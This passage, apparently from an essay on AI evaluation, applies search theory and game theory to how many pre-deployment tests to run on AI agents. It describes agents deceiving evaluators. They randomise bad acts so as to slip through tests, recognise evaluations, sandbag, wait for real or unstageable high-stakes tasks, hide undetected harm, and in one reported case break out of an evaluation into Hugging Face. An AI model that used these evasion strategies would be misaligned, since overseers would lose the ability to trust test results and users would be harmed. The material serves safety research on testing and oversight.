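A company often has more than one agent it could release, perhaps from different training runs, and it may have several test suites it could run on each. How many tests to run on one agent is a question of sample size. Search theory covers which model or test suite to examine next, and when to stop and take the best option found so far.

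### Search among similar options

The economics of search began with shoppers. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) gives an example in which half the sellers of a good ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. The expected lowest price falls to $2.25 with two visits, $2.125 with three and about $2.06 with four. Another visit, like another batch of tests, should be expected to save at least what it costs, so at 10 cents a visit a buyer who wants one unit should make three visits.

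In *Economics of Information and Job Search*, McCall (1970) let a job seeker decide after each offer whether to keep searching. If job seekers know the range of wages on offer and pay a fixed cost for each new offer, they should set a minimum acceptable wage and take the first offer above it. At the right minimum, the cost of one more offer equals the average amount by which that offer would beat the minimum, counting that amount as zero for offers below it.

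In both search models, the options look the same until the searcher examines them, so the order doesn't matter. A company choosing between a cautious update of its old AI model and an ambitious new one needs a rule for options that differ from the start.

### Weitzman's rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) models a search through closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. The searcher knows the probabilities of the rewards in each box and the cost of opening it. She opens boxes one at a time, paying for each, and at the end keeps only the best reward she has found, or a fallback if nothing beats it.

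Each box has a reservation value z, which solves

E[max(x − z, 0)] = c,

where x is the reward in the box and c is the cost of opening it. The left side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counting smaller rewards as zero. A searcher who already holds a sure payoff of z is therefore indifferent between opening the box and stopping.

At each step, the searcher should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, stopping when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better on average if the rewards are independent. Each reservation value depends on one box alone, so a company with ten candidates can do ten short calculations instead of comparing more than three million possible orders.

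Suppose it costs 2 to find out what a candidate model is worth. Model A is worth 100 with probability 0.5, and model B is worth 200 with probability 0.2. Otherwise the model is unfit for release and the company gets 0. The figures for these two models, and the application of search theory to AI agents throughout, are illustrative and come from no published source. The reservation values are:

- Model A: 0.5 × (100 − z) = 2, so z = 96.
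- Model B: 0.2 × (200 − z) = 2, so z = 190.

The company should test B first, although B is worth only 40 on average and A is worth 50. If it starts with A, it will always pay for both tests, because even if A turns out to be worth 100, B has a one-in-five chance of being better. If it starts with B and B works, it can stop, since A can't be worth more than 100. That happens 20% of the time and saves the 2 that the second test would cost, so starting with B is worth 76.4 on average, compared with 76 for starting with A.

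The difference is small because the tests are cheap. A long shot can be worth testing first because it can end the search early. In Weitzman's example, a firm has two technologies that might lower its production costs. One is cheaper and quicker to develop, has the higher average payoff and is less risky. The firm should still start with the other, because it has a 20% chance of a much larger saving.

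The size of the loss from releasing an unfit model doesn't affect the order. Model B's reservation value is 190 whether that loss would be 400 or 4,000, because a company that tests B and finds it unfit won't release it. The order also holds up under fairly large errors in the estimate of B's chances. B still comes first if its probability of success is only 2%, which gives it a reservation value of 100.

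The rule requires that the company be able to test every candidate if it needs to. If it has time for only one, it should test A, because the expected payoff is 48, compared with 38 from testing B. An outside evaluator with four days, as SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra, could easily have time for only one.

### Slow and dangerous tests

Weitzman's full equation also allows for delay. If β is the share of a payoff that remains after the time a test takes, the reservation value solves

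c = β × E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z.

The last term is the loss from waiting for a payoff that the searcher could have had immediately. Suppose, as before, that each working day of delay reduces the value of a release by 1%. If testing A takes one day and testing B takes 20, A's reservation value is about 94 and B's is about 89, so the company should test A first.

In a footnote, Weitzman suggests that 1 − β could instead be the probability that examining an option causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and eliminates every reward. This reading is more plausible now than it might have seemed in 1979, because agents have broken into Hugging Face from inside an evaluation. If testing B carries a 10% risk of such an accident, B's reservation value falls from 190 to 121. If the risk is above about 16% and testing A is safe, A should come first.

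This treats an accident as the loss of the company's own prospects. Harm to outsiders would have to go into c as an additional cost.

### Deploying without a test

In Weitzman's model, the searcher has to open a box before taking what is in it, but a developer can release a model without testing it. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied what changes when the searcher can take a box without opening it.

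Suppose an unfit model is useless but harmless, so that releasing it untested yields 0, the same as releasing nothing. The company should still test B first, but if B fails it should release A without testing it. A test of A couldn't lead to a better decision, because the only alternative is to release nothing. Skipping that test saves 2 in the 80% of cases where B fails, which raises the expected payoff from 76.4 to 78.

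Now suppose an unfit model causes a loss of 400. Releasing A untested is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −150, so the company will never do it, and Weitzman's rule applies as before.

Doval also gives each box a backup value b, which solves E[max(b − x, 0)] = c. A searcher with only one box should take it unopened when her fallback is below b, open it when her fallback is between b and the reservation value, and leave it alone when her fallback is higher still. For the coding agent with a 10% chance of misalignment and a perfect test that costs 2, the equation is 0.1 × (b + 400) = 2, so b is −380. Holding the agent back is worth 0, which is far above −380, so the company should test. The backup value reaches 0 only when the test costs 40, which is also the most that perfect information about this agent can be worth.

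The option to skip a test therefore matters most when the company already trusts a candidate and the test is expensive. With several such candidates, the best order of inspection may depend on what earlier tests find. Doval describes a student with offers from three schools who can visit each one before choosing. The student should visit school C first. If C is middling, the student should visit A next. If C is worthless, the student should visit B next, because they can still accept A unseen if B also disappoints.

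Finding the best plan can then be hard. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) reports that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. It also reports a 2008 result by Guha and colleagues that a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to open before taking them, and which to take unopened if at all, can always get at least 80% of the best possible payoff.

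### Candidates that share flaws

Two models from the same laboratory often share much of their training data and many of their training methods. If one has learned to cheat on its tasks, the other is more likely to have learned to cheat too. This breaks the assumption that rewards are independent, and it can change both the order of testing and when to stop.

Suppose model B is a further-trained version of model A and inherits any serious flaw that A has. Taken separately, each has the same chance of success as before, but B can now work only if A does. If the company starts with A and A fails, it can stop, because B must fail too. Starting with A now takes 1.5 tests on average, compared with 1.8 for starting with B, so the company should start with A, for a payoff of 67 instead of 66.4. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should prefer to open a box if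 they can learn a lot about the others from its contents, but he saw no simple rule for this.

A shared flaw has a larger effect on when to give up. Suppose a company has a long list of candidates, each with a 50% chance of working. A working candidate is worth 100, and each test costs 2. If the candidates' chances are independent, every failure leaves the next candidate's chance at 50%, and the company should continue until one works or the list runs out. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the training method ruins every candidate, and that otherwise each has a 5/6 chance of working. Before any tests, each candidate still has a 50% chance. After one failure, the next candidate's chance is 17%, after two it is 3.3%, and after three it is about 0.6%. A fourth test would then be worth less than 0.6, well below its cost of 2, so the company should stop. It would do better to spend the money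 on changing the training method.

*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) studies a general version of this problem, in which a hidden "scenario" determines the probabilities for all the boxes. Part of the searcher's task is to work out which scenario she is in.

General methods for correlated boxes offer weak guarantees. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such guarantees and showed that a searcher who knows the correlations only from samples cannot efficiently come close to the best fully flexible strategy. A method in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) updates the probabilities after each box and uses a generalised reservation value to choose the next. When the aim is to minimise the price paid plus the cost of searching, its total is at most 4.428 times that of the best fixed order. A later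 paper, cited in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026), lowers this factor to 4.

A factor of four is little use to a company with two candidates, but with so few it can work out every possible order, as in the example above. The hard part is estimating how likely the candidates are to share a flaw.

### Breadth or depth

A test doesn't have to reveal everything about a candidate, so the company can look briefly at many models or closely at a few. Weitzman noted that his model leaves out research that can stop partway. Beyhaghi and Cai describe an extension by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) in which each box is inspected in several stages, and the searcher must complete them all before taking its reward. Each box then has a reservation value at every stage, and the searcher always continues with the box whose current value is highest.

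Suppose the full test now costs 10, and the company can first screen a model for 1. Every sound model passes the screening, and so does a quarter of the unfit ones. Model B then passes 40% of the time, and a pass raises its chance of success from 20% to 50%. Its reservation value before screening solves

0.4 × (0.5 × (200 − z) − 10) = 1,

which gives 175. The same calculation for A gives 85.5.

| Model | Reservation value with no screening available | Before screening | After passing |
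|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| B | 150 | 175 | 180 |

The company should screen B and, if it passes, run B's full test before looking at A. Good news about a candidate raises its reservation value, which favours testing it further, while mediocre news can favour switching to another candidate. For example, if a less conclusive screening left B with a chance of success below about 8.7%, its reservation value would drop below 85.5, and the company should turn to A and keep B in reserve.

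Screening both models at the start would lower the company's expected payoff from 69.2 to 69.0, a smaller loss than delaying a release worth 50 by half a day. Since software can screen many models at the same time, a company in a hurry has good reason to screen them all at once and save the sequential rule for the slow, expensive tests.

The staged rule fails if the company is willing to release a model after only part of its inspection. Beyhaghi and Cai cite work by Ke and Villas-Boas (2019) on a searcher who learns gradually and can take an option at any point. Even with only two options and a fallback, the searcher's best strategy can be complicated.

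### A cheap suite and a realistic one

The company also has to choose between test suites for a single model. All the results are evidence about the same agent, so this isn't exactly like Weitzman's boxes, where the searcher keeps the best result and discards the rest. But a special case of his rule is still useful: when every box might hold the same prize, the searcher should first open the one with the highest probability of success per dollar. Here the prize is a bad act that proves the agent is misaligned, so the company should start with the suite that has the highest probability, per dollar, of revealing such an act.

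Suppose a broad suite of standard tasks costs 1 and exposes 60% of misaligned agents, while a realistic suite costs 20, mostly through delay, and exposes 90%. The broad suite should go first because it is far more likely to expose a misaligned agent per unit of cost. If the prior probability of misalignment, π, is 10% and the company runs the second suite only when the first finds no bad act, the expected cost is 19.8 with the broad suite first and 20.9 with the realistic one first. Both results depend on the agent's type, so they are not independent, but the order stays the same because the prior scales both chances equally.

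Sometimes the company can't choose the order freely. For example, it may need to know that an agent passes basic checks before giving it realistic tools and data. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) shows how to calculate reservation values when each box has at most one other that must come before it, though again only for independent rewards.

Cheap tests also produce false alarms. Suppose the broad suite wrongly flags 10% of aligned agents, the realistic suite flags none of them, and results on the two suites are independent among agents of the same type. The calculation below shows when the broad suite's result should lead the company to pay for the realistic one. It applies to the running example and is not a published rule.

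Let P be the probability of misalignment after the broad suite. If P is below 20%, the company would otherwise deploy, so the realistic suite saves it 0.9 × 400 × P = 360P. This exceeds the suite's cost of 20 if P is above 5.6%. If P is above 20%, the company would otherwise hold the agent back, so running the realistic suite and deploying after a clean result is worth 100 − 140P. This exceeds the cost if P is below 57%. The realistic suite is therefore worth running only when P is between 5.6% and 57%. As in Doval's problem with one box, a closer look is worthwhile only when there is enough uncertainty.

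With a 10% prior probability of misalignment, an agent that passes the broad suite has a 4.7% chance of being misaligned, and the company should deploy it. An agent that fails has a 40% chance, and the company should test it on the realistic suite next.

| Policy with a prior of 10% | Expected payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| Deploy untested | 50 |
| Broad suite only, hold back after a failure | 64 |
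| Both suites every time | 65 |
| Realistic suite only | 66 |
| Broad suite, then the realistic one after a failure | 67.6 |

If the prior is 30%, the company should run the realistic suite after a pass instead of after a failure. A failure raises the probability of misalignment to 72%, so the company should give up on the agent without further tests. A pass lowers it only to 16%, so the agent should go on to the realistic suite. Whether to investigate failures or double-check passes therefore depends on the prior for each model, and a fixed policy can be wrong for some of them.

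Starting with the cheap, broad suite isn't always right either. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) studies a searcher who can pay a small fee to peek into a box but must still pay the full price to take it. Sometimes it is better to skip the peek and pay the full price immediately. In the running example with a prior of 10%, the company should skip the broad suite and go straight to the realistic one if the broad suite costs more than 2.6.

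It should do the same if a misaligned agent can recognise the broad suite and behave in it as an aligned one would. The suite's result then leaves the probability of misalignment at 10%, and at that probability the realistic suite is worth running anyway.

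## How many tests to run if the agent adapts to being tested

A system can adapt to tests without reasoning about them. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and tried to weed out fast replicators by checking their replication speed in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. An agent that can reason may do the same on purpose. The number of tests to run then depends on what the agent wants and how well it can tell a test from the real task.

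### The deceptive alignment game

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model this problem as a game in five steps.

1. The developer chooses a number of tests, N, and a deployment policy, which sets the probability of deployment for every possible set of results.
2. Chance decides whether the agent is aligned or misaligned, and only the agent learns which.
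3. In each test, the agent takes either a good action or the bad act.
4. The developer applies its policy.
5. If the developer deploys the agent, the agent chooses between the same two actions again, this time for real.

Test results affect the developer's and the agent's payoffs only through the deployment decision. Both get 0 if the agent isn't deployed. In deployment, the developer gets G if the agent takes the good action and −1 if it takes the bad one. An aligned agent has the same payoffs. A misaligned agent gets R from the bad action and −1 from the good one, so it would rather not be deployed than take the good action. Chen and colleagues chose this as a worst case.

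In the running example, a good deployment gains 100 and a bad act loses 400, so G is 0.25. The calculations below multiply the payoffs by 400 to keep them in the same units. They apply Chen and colleagues' formulas to illustrative figures and are not published results.

If the agent can tell a test from deployment, both types pass every test. Testing then has no value, so the company should deploy based on its prior, which gives an expected payoff of 50.

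### An agent that does not know where it is

A developer can start many copies of an agent from the same saved state, so that no copy remembers what the others did. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. If the tests also look like the real task, the agent cannot tell which test it is in, or whether it is in a test. It can only choose one probability p of behaving well, which is the same in every test and in deployment.

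Suppose the company uses the all-pass rule and deploys only if it saw no bad act. A misaligned agent that always commits the bad act never reaches deployment and gets 0. One that always behaves well reaches deployment and gets −1. It can do better by mixing the two. It passes N tests with probability pᴺ, so its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p] = pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p].

Setting the derivative to zero gives NR = (N + 1)(R + 1)p, and therefore

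p = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

This probability rises with N, because any given episode is more likely to be a test when there are more tests. It never reaches R/(R + 1), the point at which deployment would be worth nothing to the agent. More tests make the agent behave better in each test but also give it more chances to fail. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of passing all N tests always falls as N rises.

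The tests help the company in two ways. They can catch the misaligned agent before deployment, which Chen and colleagues call screening. They also make a misaligned agent that slips through behave well some of the time in deployment, because it might be in a test. Chen and colleagues call this disciplining.

The derivation assumes the agent knows or can infer the number of tests and the deployment rule. It also assumes the agent sticks to the plan that was best at the start. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that a forgetful decision-maker can have reasons to abandon such a plan partway through, but Chen and colleagues assume their agent reasons in a way that avoids this.

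### Three tests are enough when R is 1

If R is 1, the agent gains as much from the bad act in deployment as it loses from a good one. With one test, it behaves well a quarter of the time. The company therefore deploys a misaligned agent in 2.5% of all cases, and such an agent is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 400 = −275. The company's expected payoff is 90 − 6.9, or about 83, 33 more than if it deployed the agent without testing.

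| Tests | Chance of behaving well in each episode | Chance that a misaligned agent passes | Value of the tests | Added by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 37.4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% | 38.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.6% | 39.5 | 0.6 |

If each test costs 1, the company should run three tests. If each costs 0.05, it should run seven, compared with a batch of 207 for an agent that misbehaves in a fixed 1% of tests. The adaptive agent is much easier to catch here because it dislikes good work so much that it misbehaves in more than half of all episodes.

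### More tests can be worse when R is 99

Now suppose R is 99. The misaligned agent wants the bad act so much that it will put up with a lot of good behaviour for a chance to commit it.

| Tests | Chance of behaving well in each episode | Chance that a misaligned agent passes | Value of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5 |
| 4 | 79% | 39% | 39.8 |
| 24 | 95% | 29% | 42.2 |
| 100 | 98% | 14% | 41.2 |
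| 1,000 | 99% | under 0.01% | 40.0 |

The value peaks at 24 tests and then falls, even before subtracting the cost of the tests. At its peak, it exceeds 40, the most that perfect information was worth when every misaligned agent was sure to do harm in deployment.

Both results come from disciplining. Deploying a misaligned agent breaks even if it behaves well 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, and the company gains if it behaves well more often than that. The agent passes this point at five tests. From then on, the company loses by rejecting misaligned agents that fail the all-pass rule, because it would have gained from deploying them. Up to 24 tests, the improvement in the agent's behaviour outweighs the loss from extra rejections. After that, the loss is larger.

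The value rises to about 43 if the company uses a more lenient rule, running 24 tests and tolerating one bad act. Chen and colleagues show that with very many tests, a developer should deploy whenever the share of good actions is just under R/(R + 1), here 99%. The misaligned agent then behaves well almost 99% of the time and nearly always passes. The company's expected payoff approaches 99.5, compared with 90 if it deployed only aligned agents.

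The cost of testing limits how many tests a company should run. Under the all-pass rule, it should stop after four tests if each costs 1, long before the peak, and after 14 if each costs 0.05.

A catastrophic loss removes the benefit. After 24 tests, the misaligned agent still commits the bad act 5% of the time if the company deploys it. The agent is then worth about 75 on average if a bad act loses 400, but about −400 if it loses 10,000. Disciplining can make a misaligned agent worth deploying only if R is greater than 1/G. With R at 99 and a gain of 100, this condition fails once the loss reaches 9,900, and from there more tests always help. With a loss of 10,000, the company's expected payoff before costs is 78 after 24 tests and almost 89 after 100.

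A developer probably won't know R and will have to guess whether a clean record means the agent is aligned or only careful. If a bad act could be catastrophic, the developer should plan to catch misaligned agents and treat any disciplining as a bonus. Chen and colleagues also caution that a misaligned agent may be less careful if it expects the developer to replace it, should it fail, with another agent that has similar preferences.

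If the misaligned agent would rather do good work than not be deployed, testing can discipline it perfectly. Suppose it gets 1 from good behaviour in deployment and 10 from a bad act. Nine tests are then enough to make it behave well every time, and the company gets the full 100. No agent fails a test, so the testing would look like a waste of money to anyone who saw only the results.

### Whether the developer can bind itself

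A developer has commitment if it can fix its testing plan and deployment rule in advance and keep to them even when it would rather not. Chen and colleagues find that, with free tests and imperfect recall, screening works without commitment. If R is at most 1/G, the developer would still choose to follow the all-pass rule after seeing the results. As the number of tests grows, the developer's payoff under this rule approaches the payoff from deploying only aligned agents.

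If R is above 1/G, the developer loses the extra benefit of disciplining the agent. If it expected to gain from deploying misaligned agents, it would deploy whatever the tests showed, and the agent would have no reason to behave well. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its plan, the agent behaves well just often enough that deploying an agent known to be misaligned is worth exactly 0. With R at 99, the equilibrium takes five tests, and the agent behaves well 80% of the time.

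The difference is sharper when each test has a cost. If R is 1 and each test costs 1, the company still sticks to its plan of three tests, because a third test is worth about 2 after two clean ones, while a fourth is worth only about 0.8 after three.

With R at 99, the company has a reason to abandon its plan of four tests. A misaligned agent that expects four tests behaves so well that deploying it loses only 4 on average. The first test has about a 2% chance of catching such an agent, which makes the test worth less than 0.1, so the company would rather skip it. An agent that foresees this will misbehave whenever it can, and the tests become worth running again. The company therefore needs something to hold it to the plan, such as a contract with an outside evaluator.

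### A random number of tests

Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that remembers every earlier episode but cannot tell whether the current one is real. The developer keeps the agent uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random, and deploys it after that many clean results.

Suppose the company in the running example is equally likely to run any number of tests from 0 to 8. A misaligned agent does best to commit the bad act immediately, because waiting would risk doing good work in deployment without improving its odds. The company catches it eight times in nine. The company runs about 3.7 tests on average, at a cost of 1 each, for a net gain of 31.9. Three tests with imperfect recall give a net gain of 35.9 when R is 1.

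When R is high, the developer can instead make larger numbers of tests slightly more likely than smaller ones. The agent then behaves well until the last possible episode, when it knows that the task is real. If R is 99 and the developer runs up to 99 tests, a misaligned agent commits the bad act in about 1.6% of cases.

However, all of this depends on the company committing to follow the draw. When the draw calls for deployment without any test, the company knows that a misaligned agent is about to misbehave, and it would much rather run a test. More generally, there must be a last episode at which the agent would certainly misbehave. A company that is free to choose will deploy there only if it was willing to deploy on its prior. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, testing an agent with perfect recall never has positive value, and they argue that setting no upper limit on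 the number of tests does not help.

| What the company has | Highest expected payoff, R = 1 | Highest expected payoff, R = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, with imperfect recall or a random number of tests | 90 | 99.5 |
| Imperfect recall, no commitment | 90 | 90 |
| Perfect recall, no commitment | 50 | 50 |
| An agent that can tell tests from deployment | 50 | 50 |

These payoffs leave out the cost of testing, and some require a very large number of tests. The payoffs in the first three rows also depend on having tasks that the developer can imitate convincingly and whose results it can judge correctly. Chen and colleagues expect this to be hard for long, economically valuable work. They add that repeatedly running an agent with altered memories may be wrong if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

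### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 uses. A misaligned assistant now chooses how often to write insecure code, instead of doing so at the fixed 1% rate in their naive safety case, but it cannot tell tests from real work. Suppose also that it does not mind writing secure code in deployment and cares only about the insecure code it gets away with.

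The misaligned agent does best by writing insecure code at a rate of 1 in 1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about 10 times in the 10,000 uses. By Bayes' rule, a clean record lowers the company's probability of misalignment from 50% to only about 27%, whereas the naive calculation gave less than 1 in 20,000.

Running more tests barely changes the assistant's 37% chance of passing. Its best rate of bad acts is always 1/(N + 1), so it commits about one on average over the whole series, however long the series is. Its chance of passing is (N/(N + 1))ᴺ, which is 50% for one test, 39% for ten and 36.8% for a thousand, and approaches 1/e as N grows. The extra tests do reduce the harm after deployment. An assistant that passed 10,000 tests would write insecure code about once in the 10,000 uses, compared with about 10 times if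 it had faced 1,000 tests.

The result depends heavily on how the assistant feels about ordinary work. If it dislikes writing secure code in deployment just 1% as much as it values a bad act, its chance of passing 1,000 tests drops from 37% to less than 1 in 50,000. The 37% is therefore best read as what can happen with an agent that doesn't mind ordinary work, not as a general estimate of how many misaligned agents pass.

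### Clues about where the agent is

Tests rarely match real work perfectly, so an agent may pick up clues that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that a committed developer can still catch nearly every misaligned agent with enough tests, provided that everything the agent might observe in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. This holds even if the clues are accurate and correlated across tests. A misaligned agent must misbehave after some observation, because otherwise deployment would be worthless to it. That observation will eventually come up in a test, where the developer will see the agent misbehave.

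The number of tests needed can rise a lot, though. Suppose R is 1 and the agent gets a hint in each episode, in tests and in deployment, about whether it is being tested. If the hint is right 90% of the time, it takes about 35 tests to catch as many misaligned agents as three tests catch without hints. If the agent recognises tests 99% of the time, 100 tests catch only 63% of misaligned agents.

Chen and colleagues find that if R is above 1 and there are enough tests, the developer gains when better clues help the agent recognise deployment, and loses when they help it recognise tests. They show this for a developer that cares equally about the good action and the bad act. An agent that can choose when to act badly in deployment has more to gain from being deployed, so it behaves better during the tests.

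The analysis changes if some observations can occur only in deployment. Kovařík and colleagues discuss a case in which the agent sees either proof of whether it is in a test or in deployment, or nothing informative. It always behaves well when it has proof of a test and always misbehaves when it has proof of deployment. Without proof, its behavior depends on whether proof is more common in tests or in deployment.

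If proof is common in tests and rare in deployment, an episode without proof is the best chance the agent is likely to get, so it misbehaves then. Some tests also lack proof, so running more of them can catch it. If proof is common in deployment, the agent can wait for it before misbehaving. It behaves well in every test, so adding tests doesn't help catch it.

Suppose R is 1, tests never reveal that they are tests, and the agent gets proof of deployment 60% of the time. One test catches 37.5% of misaligned agents, two catch 31%, three catch 18%, and four or more catch none. In the running example, the value of testing is 22.8 with one test, 23.8 with two, 22.5 with three, and 20 with four or more. The remaining 20 comes entirely from disciplining, because in the 40% of deployments without proof, the agent behaves well in case it is in a test. At a cost of 1 per test, one test is very slightly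 better than two, and every test from the third on is wasted.

With a long series of tests, the agent can adopt this strategy if its chance of proof in deployment is above 1/(R + 1). This threshold is 50% when R is 1 and 1% when R is 99. An agent that wants the bad act more will therefore find it worth waiting for a rarer safe opportunity.

### How well current models recognise tests

The best-documented evidence on whether models notice tests comes from Kovařík and colleagues, who wrote mostly before May 2025. They reported that models got middling scores on benchmarks of situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and what situation it is in. They also gave examples of commercial models noticing an evaluation. In one, Claude 3.7 worked out that it was taking a test, considered giving wrong answers on purpose so that it would not seem too capable, then decided to answer correctly.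 Kovařík and colleagues expected such awareness to improve, and several generations of models have followed, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to the models developers test now.

METR's account of the Hugging Face attack and Dan Selsam's remarks quoted by NPR both suggest that AI systems in 2026 can be aware of being evaluated. Neither reports how often an agent correctly recognises a test or how often it correctly recognises deployment, and the game-theoretic models need both rates. An agent that always suspects it is being tested would look highly aware in an evaluation, but it could not use that suspicion to pick a safe moment for a bad act.

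A developer therefore needs to know both how often its tests make the agent suspicious and whether the agent can ever be confident that a task is real. The second is harder to measure, because the developer would have to study the agent during real work.

The cost of staging tests is another reason to worry about high-stakes tasks in particular. A strategic agent can treat a situation as real, without proof, if it judges that staging the situation would cost more than anyone would pay for a test. Important work tends to involve a lot of detailed information that has to fit together, so the tasks on which an agent could do the most harm are likely to be the most expensive to imitate. An agent could then behave well in every test that developers can afford and wait for a task that would be too expensive to stage.

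In the game, a situation that is impractical to stage corresponds to an observation that never occurs in a test. Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such situations, and if R is 99, a 1% chance of meeting one would be enough to make a long series of tests useless for screening.

The argument is a conjecture, and it applies only to an agent that is misaligned, patient and good at estimating costs. Staging is also cheaper for a laboratory that can test agents on its own real projects, but even these tests have to prevent the agent's actions from having real effects, and this is harder to hide from the agent when the work is more consequential. Restricting what the agent can see in both tests and deployment also helps, but makes the agent less useful. For high-stakes uses, money may be better spent on more realistic tests or tighter limits in deployment than on more of the usual tests.

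### Harm that nobody notices

The all-pass rule assumes that the developer recognises every bad act. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option called pretending, which is the most harmful thing the agent can do without any risk of detection. A misaligned agent prefers pretending to honest work, though it likes the open bad act more than either. It therefore never does honest work, but its record looks as if it did.

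With the payoffs of the coding example, more tests can make this problem worse. Suppose an open bad act is worth 1 to the agent and unnoticed harm is worth u. By the same derivation as before, the agent gives up open bad acts entirely once u is at least 1/(N + 1). It then passes every test and does a little harm in every use. The threshold for u falls from a quarter with three tests to about a thousandth with 1,000 tests.

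Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer fails to notice. A slightly wasteful program is worth accepting to deter open sabotage, but a well-hidden security hole may be as bad as an obvious one. A company worried about hidden security holes would benefit more from reviewing its existing test records closely than from running more tests.

### Paying to examine the other player

When Chen and colleagues study what happens without commitment, they assume tests are free. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and can let a company's AI manage the money. If the AI cooperates, each side earns $25,000. If the company has told it to defect, Alice loses her savings and the company takes $150,000,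 so she would normally refuse.

Now Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. The AI either cannot detect the test or cannot react to it. In one equilibrium, the company makes its AI defect 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the test five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing it. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. In another equilibrium, Alice expects the AI to defect and walks away.

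The 7% follows from the price of the examination. If Alice sometimes examines and sometimes doesn't, she must be indifferent between the two, so the value of the information, 7% of $100,000, must equal its cost of $7,000. A cheaper examination would make the company defect less often but wouldn't change how often Alice examines. If it cost $1,000, the company would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice would still examine five times in six, because her rate depends on what keeps the company indifferent, which the price doesn't affect.

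A version of the running example works the same way. Suppose a perfect examination costs 2, and a misaligned agent gets 1 from good behaviour in deployment and 10 from a bad act. In equilibrium the company examines 90% of agents, and a misaligned agent plans the bad act 5% of the time. The company's expected payoff is 97.5, compared with 50 if it could never examine. Only one examination in 200 finds anything, and the expected benefit of each examination exactly equals its cost. A manager who judged the programme only by what it caught would see no reason to keep it, although nearly all of its benefit comes from deterring misaligned agents.

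This equilibrium depends on Alice learning exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where she learns only how often it will defect, which is closer to what a series of tests can show about an agent that acts at random. Alice now earns $20,000 if the other side's robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, so she breaks even on average when it cooperates 83.3% of the time. The other side has a reason to build a robot that cooperates exactly that often. Alice would then expect no gain from dealing with it and could not recover the $2,000 cost of an examination, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to deal.

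Examination becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially, which gains her $10,000 if it cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it doesn't. To earn her full trust, the robot must now cooperate about 88% of the time, which leaves her nearly $6,000 on average before she pays for the examination. A developer that can choose a limited release is in a similar position, because the agent must be good enough to make a full release better than a limited one, not just better than no release.

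### When information has negative value

Free information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off, because she can ignore it. In a game it can, because the other players may respond to her having it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, trace this point to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and give two examples in which an AI adviser informs someone defending against an attacker.

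In their simpler example, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true or decline to guess. A wrong guess is so harmful that an uninformed defender declines, and the attacker chooses an action that gives her a payoff of 3. If an adviser privately tells her the true state, she will guess correctly. The attacker expects this and switches to an action that gives her 2. She would do better if everyone knew that the adviser had to stay silent, but an adviser who is free to speak will always want to help.

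In the other example, an adviser can publicly prove whether the defender is strong or weak. Without the adviser, the attacker cannot tell and makes a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. With the adviser, a strong defender's type becomes public, so the attacker infers from silence that the defender is weak and makes a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5.

The ability to examine another player can also leave everyone worse off. The 2023 paper on simulation describes two potential business partners, one of whom would keep his profits behind a password. If the other could easily predict his password, she would steal the money. He foresees this and refuses the venture, so both miss out on the profits.

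Something similar can happen to the company in the running example when R is 99. If it always learned the agent's type before deciding, it would deploy only aligned agents and get 90. If it did not know the type and had committed to the lenient rule, it could get almost 99.5, because misaligned agents would behave well nearly all the time. Knowing the type hurts the company only if it cannot stop itself from acting on that knowledge. If a bad act could lose 9,900 or more, a misaligned agent would not be worth deploying even under the lenient rule, so the company should want to know the type.

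## How an agent's patience changes what a longer test reveals

So far, we have assumed that a misaligned agent gains nothing from a bad act during a test and loses nothing by waiting. Both assumptions fail if the test offers something the agent wants and deployment is weeks away. An agent with a low discount factor (δ) may then misbehave for a small gain during the test, while a more patient one behaves well and waits for a larger gain after deployment. A developer can try to lengthen the test so that fewer misaligned agents find the wait worthwhile.

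### When an agent will wait

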